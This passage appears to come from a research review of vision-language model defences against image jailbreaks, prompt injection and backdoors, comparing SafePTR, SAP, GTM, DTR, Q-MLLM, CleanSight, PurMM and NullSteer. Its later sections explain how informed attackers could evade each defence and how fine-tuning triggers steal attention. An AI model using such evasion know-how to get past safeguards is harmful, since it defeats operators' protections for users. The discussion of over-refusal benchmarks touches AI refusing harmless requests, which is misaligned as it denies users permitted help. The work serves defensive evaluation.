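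I can't confidently name a single cause from this evidence, but the layer probably explains more than the others, and the type of attack probably determines how much an early loss matters. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that, among FigStep inputs to Qwen2.5-VL, attention from the text to the visual tokens was higher in those the model handled well than in those it handled badly. The model seems to refuse when it has processed the image properly.

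### An experiment that would decide

Deleting a token removes its content and shifts the attention it received to other tokens. Silencing the token instead, by keeping its key and setting its value to zero, separates these two effects. The token still receives attention but contributes nothing. The three accounts of the background then predict different attack success rates.

| Account of the background | Background deleted | Background silenced |
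|---|---|---|
| It carries harmful cues (SafePTR) | Falls | Falls |
| It absorbs attention (SAP) | Rises | Stays the same |
| It fits the text poorly and disturbs the model (OOD-VTP) | Falls | Falls |

An experiment could test SafePTR's account against OOD-VTP's by first silencing background tokens that deviate from the safety instruction but get a lot of attention, and then those that deviate little and get little attention. People would have to outline the background by hand, so that no method's own score defines it. The text should stay intact, and the input should contain no safety instruction. A control would remove the same number of random tokens.

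Running this deletion experiment on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, at layers 0, 2, 8 and 14, would test the other explanations. If deletion makes one model less safe at layer 2 but safer at layer 14 against the same attack, the layer explains the difference. The judge would need to count harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers separately.

### Backdoors, where the tokens stand out

Attention is a much clearer signal in backdoor attacks. The attacker adds images containing a trigger, such as a small patch, to a model's fine-tuning data and pairs them with a fixed answer. The fine-tuned model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

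Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that the trigger's tokens take attention away from the user's text, an effect they call attention stealing. In the middle layers, visual tokens normally receive much less attention than the text, but a trigger reverses this. When the researchers spread the attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still there.

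Their defence, CleanSight, looks for this reversal before it removes anything. For each attention head *h* in layer *l*, it computes

$$S^{l,h} = \frac{\text{attention to visual tokens}}{\text{attention to prompt tokens}}$$

from the position that predicts the next word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it uses layers 10 to 12, which with 32 heads each gives 96 ratios. It compares them with the averages for clean images, measuring each difference in standard deviations, and flags the input if the combined distance exceeds the 99th percentile for clean images. Only then does it block the visual tokens that any head attends to abnormally, for all later layers and for the whole answer.

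*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026; a different team from DTR's) has no such check. In each layer, it groups the visual tokens by how much attention they receive and takes the group that receives the most as candidates. It then selects only the candidates that lie near those found in the deeper layers, sets them to zero and runs the model again. On LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned for ScienceQA, the share of triggered images that produced the attacker's answer fell from 99.6% to 0.8%.

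In this case a tiny subset of tokens does carry the attack. PurMM's standard trigger is a black square in the centre of the image, with sides one sixteenth as long as the image's. On a square image in LLaVA-1.5, the trigger is 21 pixels wide and touches four of the 576 tokens, or 0.7%. The test also included a random control, which SafePTR's lacked. Zeroing a random 20% of tokens left the attack's success rate at 99.2%, as expected, since the chance of hitting all four trigger tokens is about one in 600.

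The same probably won't hold for jailbreaks. A backdoored model has been fine-tuned to respond to its trigger, so it attends to the trigger although nothing in the question calls for it. With a FigStep image, the model attends to the writing because the user asked about it. It would do the same with a harmless shopping list, so high attention alone doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

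CleanSight's detector worked better with a separate attention ratio for each head than with an average over heads. Wang and colleagues found something similar with SAP, a jailbreak defence that adjusts attention in each head separately. When they used the average instead, ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 67.3%, slightly worse than the 65.9% without SAP. OOD-VTP averages over heads, so a version that keeps them separate would be worth trying.

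### Safety and ordinary ability side by side

The table gives each result without the defence, then with it. The baseline for SAP is a model already pruned by TRIM, and for Q-MLLM it is LLaVA-1.5, because Q-MLLM is a separately trained model.

| Defence | Model | Visual tokens affected | Safety (%) | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePTR | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10%, then restored | FigStep ASR: 51.0 → 1.6 | MM-Vet: 30.3 → 32.3 |
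| SafePTR without restoration | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | FigStep ASR: 51.0 → 3.8 | MM-Vet: 30.3 → 24.5 |
| SAP, image only | LLaVA-1.5-7B with TRIM | 10 tokens weakened, 14 swapped | FigStep ASR: 62.2 → 47.8 | MM-Vet: 35.7 → 33.3 |
| OOD-VTP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25% | FigStep refusals: 19.0 → 25.5 | OCRBench: 861 → 855 |
| OOD-VTP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75% | FigStep refusals: 19.0 → 31.5 | OCRBench: 861 → 753 |
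| GTM | Qwen2-VL-7B | 5% | Prompt injection (VMA) ASR: 90.5 → 0.0 | MM-Vet: 62.3 → 56.8 |
| DTR | LLaVA-1.5-7B | All reweighted | ASR over ten attacks: 64.4 → 7.3 | MME perception: 1473.9 → 1448.6 |
| Q-MLLM | Q-MLLM-7B | All replaced | FigStep ASR: 57.0 → 3.4 | MM-Vet: 29.2 → 27.9 |
| CleanSight | Qwen3-VL-32B | Only in flagged images | Backdoor (BadNet) ASR: 100 → 0 | VQAv2: 86.3 → 85.3 |
| PurMM | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Most-attended group | Backdoor ASR: 99.6 → 0.8 | ScienceQA: 87.3 → 84.6 |

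The table doesn't rank the defences, because ASR and refusal rates measure different things and the attacks range from printed words to planted triggers. The papers also judge success differently. Wang and colleagues first searched FigStep answers for refusal phrases and then asked GPT-4o-mini whether the model had carried out the instruction, while a backdoor attack counts as successful if the attacker's chosen phrase appears. Across the papers discussed so far, LLaVA-1.5 without any defence scores between 27.9 and 36.2 on MM-Vet, a wider range than the effect of any defence in the table.

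Comparisons within each paper are safer, and they show that targeted deletion does a lot of damage for the number of tokens removed. Masking the 5% of tokens that GTM selects lowered Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score by 9%, and SafePTR's deletion without restoration did more damage than the random deletion of 75% mentioned earlier. The selection rules evidently pick tokens that the models need to answer ordinary questions.

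Wang and colleagues give a plausible reason. The model has to understand a picture to carry out a harmful request shown in it, so the tokens that make the attack work are often the ones that make the model useful. In their test, removing the foreground lowered both attack success and ScienceQA accuracy, which fits this explanation.

Restoring tokens can reduce this loss, and so can acting only on suspicious inputs. In the appendix to *Test-Time Attention Purification*, CleanSight wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of clean inputs in its standard tests on LLaVA-1.5, somewhat more than the 1% its threshold implies. It left the other clean inputs unchanged. If GTM had a detector with a 4% false-alarm rate, its average loss on MM-Vet would shrink from 5.5 points to about 0.2. But CleanSight's detector recognises the effects of a trained trigger, and nobody has shown that a similar ratio would identify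 jailbreaks.

### Why text in images suffers most

A model can usually still answer general questions about an image after a defence deletes some of its tokens, because most objects cover many tokens. If a dog fills 60 tokens and the defence deletes 20, the other 40 still show a dog. But a price on a label may fit into two tokens, and without one of them the model can't tell $139 from $109.

The damage from permanently deleting image tokens depends on how much information the model has already extracted from them. OOD-VTP deleted three quarters of the image tokens, but the OCRBench score fell by only 13%, presumably because the model had extracted much of the text before the deletion.

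SafePTR's restoration recovers the general scores, probably because the later layers get a full sequence and a gap of two layers does little harm when the question is simple, such as one about a dog. Reading text may be more sensitive to the gap if the model needs those layers to join letters into words or match a number with its label. The evidence is mixed, since MM-Vet reading scores rose slightly on LLaVA-1.5 but fell on DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2 reads far better to begin with, so its score may have had more room to fall. Running SafePTR on OCRBench with and without restoration would test whether the gap harms reading.

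### Why MME and MM-Vet miss over-refusal

A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR (0%) and refusal rate (100%). Tests of ordinary ability are supposed to rule this out, and they do detect defences that refuse or fail indiscriminately. AdaShield's low MM-Vet scores are an example.

MME and MM-Vet are much less likely to reveal a defence that refuses selectively. MME's questions cover subjects like colours, positions, film posters and landmarks, and neither benchmark is designed to include harmless requests that look dangerous. If two of MM-Vet's 218 questions involved a knife or a toy gun and a defence made the model refuse both, the score would fall by at most 0.9 points, less than half the gain that SafePTR reports on the same test. Such refusals would affect a cook who photographs kitchen knives every day much more than they would affect the score.

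MOSSBench (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how often multimodal models refuse harmless requests. It has 300 such requests with images, of three kinds: some contain an object that looks riskier than it is, some contain something harmful that the context negates, and some invite a harmful misreading. Some of the 20 models tested refused often, including one that refused 76% of the requests, and safer models tended to refuse more.

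The requests with negated harm would be a particularly good test of token deletion. In a "no weapons" sign, a few tokens show the bar across the gun. A defence that removes those tokens but keeps the ones showing the gun makes a harmless picture look suspicious.

The main evaluations of SafePTR, SAP, OOD-VTP and GTM don't test for over-refusal with MOSSBench or any similar benchmark. The closest results for token-level defences come from retrained or reweighted models. Q-MLLM refused to describe most pictures with alcohol or knives. DTR greatly increased refusals on VLGuard's questions with safe images, but those questions were harmful. Any-Depth Alignment's very low false-alarm rate was measured on text prompts. So there is evidence of serious over-refusal for Q-MLLM and hardly any evidence either way for the other defences.

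### How old the tested models are

Most of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023; Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 from 2024; and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025. SAP's experiments use only LLaVA-1.5-7B. DTR's experiments include the larger InternVL-2.5-26B and Llama 4 Scout, where there was less room for improvement.

The newest model in these tests is Qwen3-VL, from late 2025. CleanSight cut ASR from 100% to 0% for all three kinds of backdoor on the versions with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. VQAv2 scores mostly changed by about a point or less, and the largest loss was 2.6 points, on the 32-billion version. This is good evidence that attention stealing isn't limited to older models, but it isn't direct evidence about jailbreaks. The main tests of the jailbreak defences SafePTR, SAP, OOD-VTP and GTM include no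 published results on Qwen3-VL.

Newer model designs could change how well these methods work. Qwen3-VL feeds image features into several early layers of the language model as well as into its input. GTM zeroes tokens only at the input, so some of the information it removes might re-enter a layer later. A fixed percentage of tokens is also harder to interpret in models that vary the number of visual tokens with image size, because 10% of a large scan can be hundreds of tokens.

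None of the papers tests an open-weight model released in 2026, and none documents a product that uses its method. A company could be using a similar defence without publishing it, since the operator of a closed model can access the hidden states and attention that these defences need.

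## Whether the defences hold against attackers who know them

Most of the attacks in these tests are older than the defences. For example, Gong and colleagues designed FigStep's images in 2023 to get past undefended models, so a defence that stops them has stopped only a fixed set of inputs. A real attacker can change the input after a refusal and try again, and one who has read the defence's paper knows what to change.

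### What an adaptive test needs

In an adaptive test, the attacker should know the whole defence, including its settings, and should optimise the attack against the defended model. If the attacker works on the undefended model and the researchers switch the defence on afterwards, they learn only whether the attack happens to survive. They also need to state a budget, such as how far the attacker may change each pixel, how many optimisation steps they may run or how many inputs they may send. For a set *D* of harmful requests and a budget *B*, the attack success rate (ASR) becomes

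$$\text{ASR}(B) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{an attacker with budget } B \text{ gets a harmful answer to } x\big]$$

An ordinary benchmark roughly measures how often an attacker succeeds with one prepared attempt per request. On FigStep, SafePTR leaves LLaVA-1.5-7B with an ASR of 1.6%. If every request had that chance at each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed on 15% of requests and a hundred on 80%. Blind repetition would succeed less often in practice, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, but an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal.

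Reporting ASR against the budget also helps check the attack. If ASR falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably poorly run, because an attacker who may change the pixels more can always choose to change them less.

### Who can see inside the model

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the answer, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Even a black-box attacker may know how the defence works from reading the paper that describes it.

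Neither SafePTR nor DTR protects against someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because that person can switch the defence off. The defences matter when a company runs the model for others, or when an attacker plants an image for someone else's system to process. In both cases the attacker usually can't see the running model's hidden states. But if the company uses an open model with a published defence, the attacker can build a copy and practise on it with full access. Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimised images rarely transfer between different models, but this offers little protection when the copy is the same model. A white-box test is therefore a reasonable worst case even for a hosted service.

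The table shows how six defences fare by this standard. One of them, NullSteer (March 2026), changes hidden states instead of removing tokens. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests it against an attacker who knows its settings.

| Defence | Assumed attacker | Test against an informed attacker | ASR with the defence |
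|---|---|---|---|
| SafePTR | Not defined in the main text | None in the main text | – |
| Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP) | Black-box, unaware of SAP | Left to future work | – |
| Gradient Token Masking (GTM) | Optimises the image, unaware of GTM | Appendix only | 31.8% |
| DTR | Knows how DTR works | 50 inputs, one model | 18% |
| Q-MLLM | White-box | Standard gradient attacks on the defended model | 0% to 2.5% |
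| NullSteer | Knows the steering vectors and their strength | Four perturbation sizes, one model | 19.3% at 64/255 |

### SafePTR's fixed reference and fixed quota

Chen and colleagues publish SafePTR's safety instruction, the layers it operates on and the share of tokens it deletes (10%), and they say they provide the code. The defence therefore can't depend on secrecy.

SafePTR deletes a fixed quota of the tokens that lie furthest from the safety instruction, because it assumes that harmful tokens lie further away than others do. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in attacks whose designers had no reason to avoid it. An attacker who knows the defence has a reason to make harmful tokens resemble the instruction, or to make harmless tokens deviate more. Harmful tokens survive if enough harmless ones lie further away to fill the quota.

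SafePTR seems to have some margin, since deleting 5% of tokens already stopped most attacks in the ablation. If the ranking put the most important tokens first, the defence might still work when up to half of its 10% quota went to the wrong tokens. This is a rough estimate, because the same settings also delete parts of the question.

An attacker who knows which kinds of image work best against SafePTR can exceed its average attack success rate (ASR) without devising a new attack. On MM-SafetyBench, the average ASR is 1.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it is 8.2% for images that combine a picture and writing about physical harm. For MiniGPT-4, the average is 8.0% and the highest rate is 16.3%, for writing about illegal activity.

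### Does the variety of pruning methods protect SAP?

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the pruning method nor SAP. In an appendix, they concede that attackers could adapt to any such defence once it is exposed, but argue that adapting to SAP would be difficult. An attacker would have to work out which tokens SAP restores and which it treats as malicious anchors. Both depend on the underlying pruning method, of which more than a hundred exist, and operators often combine several. The attacker would then have to optimise against every possible configuration at once, which Wang and colleagues call a "combinatorial explosion".

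The argument is somewhat convincing when an attacker optimises pixels without knowing which pruning method the operator uses. An image tuned to the tokens one method selects might fail under another. If the operator also switched methods at random between requests, the attacker would need an image that works under all of them.

A service runs only one or a few configurations, however many methods researchers have published, so an attacker has to beat only those. The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly which tokens SAP changes, because an attack only has to produce a harmful answer often enough.

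SAP's own results are the best evidence against the argument. Gong and colleagues made the FigStep images without any knowledge of pruning, yet the same images, unchanged, succeeded 35% to 48% of the time against SAP with each of the five pruning methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

Two of Wang and colleagues' robustness checks also suggest that hidden details do not protect SAP. ASR changed very little when they reworded the safety instruction or changed the random seed, which changes the restored tokens. They present this stability as a strength, and it does help operators, but it also means that an attacker could probably practise well enough on a copy of SAP with a different seed and instruction.

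An adaptive test would be most informative for the version of SAP that also acts on text. Its attack success rate is between 8% and 20%, so an attacker has more protection to remove. Attackers can also reword the text freely, because they write it.

### Few critical tokens, and attention as a guide

Zhang and colleagues give GTM's attacker more power than Wang and colleagues give SAP's. The attacker optimises an image against the protected model and, in some tests, may change the pixels without limit. But the main tests apply GTM only after the image is finished. Zhang and colleagues interpret the low success rates in these tests as evidence that GTM disrupts the optimisation behind the attacks. That optimisation had already ended, so GTM disrupted the resulting image.

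The 31.8% success rate in the appendix is far above the rates for ordinary perturbation jailbreaks, which are at most 0.9%. It would correspond to 35 successes if the test used the usual 110 trials. An attacker could also gain a good deal without optimising against GTM, by choosing a target that begins like the normal answer.

GTM depends on an attack being concentrated in a few tokens. Ordinary optimisation produced such images, but it did not reward spreading the effect across more tokens. An attacker who knows that GTM masks only 5% of the tokens has a reason to build in redundancy by spreading the effect, and redundancy probably helped the moving patches survive.

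GTM might make this harder because its mask depends on the user's text as well as the image. The mask changes with each request, so an image meant for many requests has to work despite those changes. Prompt injection attackers often need such an image because they don't know what the user will ask, but a jailbreak attacker writes the request and can tailor the image to it.

OOD-VTP uses the text's attention to decide which image tokens to keep. In a jailbreak, the attacker chooses that text and so has some control over the attention. Gu and colleagues' tests with transferred images don't show how OOD-VTP would perform against an attacker who optimised both the image and the text.

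Safety Reminder relies on a classifier to detect from the model's hidden states that an answer has become harmful. The six attacks in Tang and colleagues' main results all predate the method, so none was designed to keep those hidden states looking harmless to the classifier. Safety Reminder acts during the answer, which gives it another chance to catch an attack, but a white-box attacker can also compute how an image affects later hidden states.

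### DTR's test with 50 inputs

Jiang and colleagues tested DTR against two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker blanked out the visual tokens that mattered most or least. In the second, which they consider stronger, the attacker knew how DTR works and changed the image, by at most 16/255 per pixel, to reduce how far DTR could shift the model towards refusal by reweighting tokens. They ran the second attack on the first 50 inputs from HADES, using LLaVA with Llama 2.

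| | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without DTR (%) | 32 | 68 |
| ASR with DTR (%) | 12 | 18 |

With DTR, the adaptive attack succeeded on nine of the 50 inputs (18%) and the ordinary attack on six (12%). Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 18% runs from about 10% to 31%. The inputs were also the first 50 in HADES, so they may not be representative. HADES has five categories of harm, and if it is sorted by category, all 50 could come from one of them.

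Jiang and colleagues explain the result as a dilemma for the attacker. An image must push the model away from refusal to jailbreak it, but DTR can detect and reverse that push. If the image doesn't push the model away from refusal, DTR won't detect it, but the model's own safeguards will still work.

I don't think the numbers support this explanation. If the two goals conflicted, pursuing both should have weakened the attack on the undefended model, but the attack's success rate more than doubled. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction gives attackers a useful target, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with a conflict between the goals.

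DTR stopped about 63% of the ordinary attacks that had worked without the defence and about 74% of the adaptive ones. An attack designed to evade DTR should lose a smaller share of its successes than an ordinary attack. The adaptive attack lost a larger share, so it seems to have been stronger against the model but not particularly good at evading the defence. A better test would be an attack optimised directly to get a harmful answer from the model while DTR is running.

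### Q-MLLM's white-box attacker

Zhao and colleagues give the attacker full access to Q-MLLM's architecture, weights and gradients. They also run the perturbation attacks on the defended model itself, as an adaptive test should, but they do not test an attack designed for the codebook.

The closest Zhao and colleagues come to testing an attacker who knows the defence is varying the attack's step size on a single harmful request. With steps four times the standard size, the attacker's loss took about twice as long to level off, because larger steps sometimes moved a patch to a different codebook entry. Very small steps achieved almost nothing. They argue that such a coarse search is much less effective than one without a codebook. That may be true, but changing the step size clearly affected the search's progress, which suggests that a search designed for the codebook could get further. Attacks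 on other models with quantised images have succeeded by approximating the gradients that quantisation blocks.

The filter for harmful images has had a much easier test. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can perturb images, but they measured the filter's detection rate of about 76% on unmodified photographs. That rate therefore applies to people who upload harmful pictures unaltered. The filter also depends on a small number of the codebook's 128 entries, since most harmful categories fall mainly on one or two, and an attacker with full access would know which ones.

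### NullSteer, tested with its settings known

NullSteer belongs to a group of methods called activation steering, which add a vector to the model's hidden states to make it refuse. Adding the same vector to every input can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Zhu and colleagues try to avoid this by making the added vector depend on the input. If *h* is the hidden state at a chosen layer, NullSteer replaces it with

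$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta} P h, \qquad P H_b = 0$$

The columns of *H<sub>b</sub>* are hidden states from harmless inputs. The matrix *P* removes every direction in their span, so the added term is zero for those states. Zhu and colleagues fit the matrix Δ̃ on harmful inputs so that the part left after applying *P* pushes the model towards refusal, and λ sets the strength of the push.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the harmless states are (2, 0) and (5, 0). *P* then erases the first coordinate, which maps both to (0, 0), so the defence leaves these states unchanged. *P* maps a harmful input at (3, 4) to (0, 4), which Δ̃ turns into a push towards refusal. A new harmless input at (3, 0.1) also gets a small push.

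The guarantee that harmless inputs stay unchanged covers only the sampled states and their combinations. Zhu and colleagues report that the benefit levels off at about eight harmless samples. Eight vectors span at most eight of the 5,120 dimensions in a 13-billion-parameter model, so most new harmless inputs will change at least a little. This seems to do little damage. On MiniGPT-4, the MM-Vet score rose from 19.4 to 21.1, and the score on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 87.6 to 87.8.

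In NullSteer's adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence's steering vectors and coefficients and uses gradients to optimise an image against MiniGPT-4. When each pixel could change by up to 64/255, the attack succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 19.3% with NullSteer. Attack images made without knowledge of the defence succeeded 13.6% of the time against NullSteer under the same limit, so knowing the defence raised the attacker's success rate by 5.7 percentage points. Jailbreaks also succeeded less often with NullSteer than with ASTRA, an earlier steering defence, at all four perturbation sizes.

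This result is better evidence than most token-level defences have. NullSteer adds a linear function of the hidden state, so gradients pass through it easily. Unlike Q-MLLM's result, this one can't be explained by blocked gradients.

The attack may still have been weak. Zhu and colleagues don't state the number of optimisation steps, so the budget is only partly known. Unperturbed images already had an ASR of 24.6% on the undefended model, and the optimisation only doubled that. In another of the paper's tests, perturbation attacks on undefended MiniGPT-4 succeeded 71% to 79% of the time, although the prompts or the judging may have differed. If an attack is far from its best on the undefended model, its result is weaker evidence of how much the defended model can withstand.

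The ordinary results also fail the budget check, which is that ASR should not fall when the attacker is allowed larger changes to the image. NullSteer's ASR on MiniGPT-4 was 13.6% at 64/255 but 7.3% when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. The drop is understandable for images made without knowledge of the defence, but it means the 7.3% is not an estimate of the worst case.

An attacker could also switch to another kind of attack. Zhu and colleagues derive NullSteer's steering vectors from perturbed images. In the main tests on Qwen2-VL, NullSteer kept the attack success rate of perturbed images at or below 15.8%. With vectors derived from the weakest perturbations, MM-SafetyBench images that combine pictures with writing still succeeded 38.5% of the time, down from 61.3% without a defence. An attacker who knows how the vectors were made might do better with legible writing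 than with any optimised perturbation.

### What happened to other published defences

The broadest recent re-evaluation is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

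None of the 12 defences was a token-level image defence, so the result gives a base rate but doesn't directly test SafePTR or GTM. It is still the most relevant base rate available, because the original evidence for the 12 was much like the evidence for the token-level image defences. Images may even make attacks easier, since an attacker can change pixels gradually.

A defence that passes its own developers' adaptive test may still fail against other attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences whose developers had already attempted such tests, and found that many of the tests were incomplete. DTR's 18% and NullSteer's 19.3% call for caution because both figures come from the defences' own developers.

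Even without an adaptive attacker, results can change when another team runs the test. Zhu and colleagues report ASRs of 5% to 18% for ASTRA on Qwen2-VL, across four perturbation sizes. Zhang and colleagues made images using ASTRA's procedure and measured 14% to 32%. The requests differed, and the model may have too, so both sets of figures could be correct. But the gap between them is larger than NullSteer's lead over ASTRA in any of those four settings.
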